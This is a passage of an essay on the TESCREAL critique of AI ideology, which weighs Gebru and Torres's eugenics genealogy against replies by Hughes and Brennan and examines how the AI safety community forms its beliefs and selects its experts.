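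Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In the first wave, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists encouraged some people to have more children and prevented others from having any. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change human traits within a generation. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also president of the British Eugenics Society, according to Globaia's digest of the paper. Gebru and Torres add that many people in the present movements are preoccupied with IQ and that some have defended Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.

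If this is right, the race to build AGI is an ideological project that only looks like an engineering one. Warnings about extinction would be part of that project, since they let companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while avoiding responsibility for present harm. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined purposes instead, because they argue that nobody can design proper tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

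That last argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but there is no comparable list of uses for a general AI. The companies partly address this by testing for a few disasters, which leaves most everyday harm unexamined.

Silva found that only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none mentions Black communities. Silva attributes this to the field's intellectual roots.

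Part of the contrast comes from the method. Silva's language models put each paper into a single class based on its title and abstract, with instructions to class discrimination as ethics and catastrophic risk as safety. A paper mainly about racial bias therefore could not appear among the safety papers. But this rule does not explain why so few of the safety papers mention race even in passing. The scarcity of such mentions is good evidence of a gap between the two fields, but separate funding and conferences could have caused that gap as easily as eugenics could.

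### Replies to Gebru and Torres

James Hughes had compared the singularity to the Rapture long before Gebru and Torres described its religious side, but he rejects their argument. He and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh replied in the article *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discussed what is wrong with the TESCREAL acronym and what a left-wing alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would be.

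Hughes also gives transhumanism different origins. In *Technoprogressive Worldbuilding*, he traces his own version to Enlightenment ideas of progress and to Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary who wanted a general science of organisation. The socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal also belong to this lineage. Max More's relation to Huxley is just as uncertain. In an article for the University of Fribourg, Oliver Dürr criticises Huxley's eugenics but notes that More does not credit Huxley. Huxley supplied the word "transhumanism", but that alone does not make the Extropians his followers.

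The movement's own record supports both sides. Neo-Nazis joined a ring of transhumanist websites in 2000, but two years later the World Transhumanist Association declared racial supremacy incompatible with transhumanism. Most of its members wanted people to make their own choices about enhancement, whereas the first eugenicists wanted the state to choose. That difference matters a great deal, although social pressure could make some traits compulsory in practice.

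In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. An outsider needs to know these shared assumptions to follow their argument. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, who both take voting and free speech for granted, though nobody would conclude that the two parties have one ideology. A person can also accept the case for worrying about AI without accepting transhumanism.

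The same objection applies to funding. Tallinn gave to MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Andreessen invests in companies that he hopes will speed it up. Their combined spending shows that rich people care about the subject, but not that they share a goal.

Philosophy as well as facts can affect how people prioritize and plan for AI. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change, and somebody who doesn't will not, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." But in Bostrom's model of when to launch a superintelligence, the same facts about AI can justify waiting eight months if only people now alive count, and 29 years if the priority is humanity's survival.

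Brennan also points out that Torres has called for a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, without explaining how anyone would enforce it. Yudkowsky, who belongs to the bundle by any definition, also wants a ban. They disagree about what should come afterwards, since Yudkowsky still hopes for a safe superintelligence, but the same treaty could satisfy both of them for the next few decades. Someone's ideology is therefore a poor guide to what they want done about AI.

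Kurzweil's book horrified Torres at first, then persuaded them that nobody could stop technological progress. Ten years later they were a research assistant on its sequel, but they now reject both books. In November 2026 Torres was setting up an institute to oppose TESCREAL and hoped to influence newly elected members of the American Congress. Amodei read the original book at about the same time as Torres and went on to run an AI company.

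### When an idea's origin matters

A critic can use Gebru and Torres's method against them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of secular religion to Christian debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that is where it comes from, they could still be right about AI companies. Likewise, tracing ideas about AI to eugenics would not show that a reward model is safe or that superintelligence is impossible. People have to settle those questions with arguments and experiments that do not depend on who first raised them.

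An idea's origin matters when people accept it on somebody's authority. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears experts say that it is. If the experts would say so 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false, the minister should raise the estimate to 43 per cent. But if most of them entered the field because they already believed in the danger, they might say so 80 per cent of the time even when it is false. In that case, the minister should raise the estimate only to 22 per cent.

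This is a reasonable way to use the history of the field, and it also applies to optimists. If researchers joined a company because they expected AI to go well, their optimism is equally poor evidence that it will. For the same reason, how people were selected for Bostrom's survey matters more than anything Huxley believed.

### How the field decides what it knows

Ahmed and colleagues studied this selection directly in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and competitions with prizes. They imagine a student who gets ideas from this community at each stage. The student joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds web forums that debate the future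 of AI, and decides on a career in reducing its risks. The student then takes a job building language models and reads the community's papers in spare moments.

Money helped the community grow. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes, and Ahmed and colleagues found that its grants strengthened the community and spread its ideas. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community survived.

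Belfield used the term "epistemic community" earlier and more favourably, for AI researchers in general. He worked at a Cambridge centre that studied existential risk, so he was also describing his allies. He compared AI researchers to the nuclear scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty on missile defences. He thought the researchers had influence because they were credible, had access to decision-makers, and spoke up before politicians had made up their minds. They could also refuse to work. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a military AI contract after 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. Belfield expected this influence to shrink as the subject became more political.

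A group that agrees on its terms and trusts its own members can act quickly, but the same habits make it slow to notice a shared mistake. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities. They escaped some of academia's bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths. Mainstream computer science has limits too. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes two editors who think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists restrict what its journals can publish.

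Fisher and Severini distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from sceptics who doubt it. They find that the deepest disagreement lies outside computer science, and that both sides depend on beliefs about history that no knowledge of neural networks could confirm. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, thought that almost all growth follows an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it has since passed 90 per cent. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

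Fisher and Severini want governments to consult a wider range of experts about where AI is going. Historians and economists could help judge forecasts that extend a trend for decades. They would be less useful in deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because that depends on tests that few people outside AI companies and government institutes can run.
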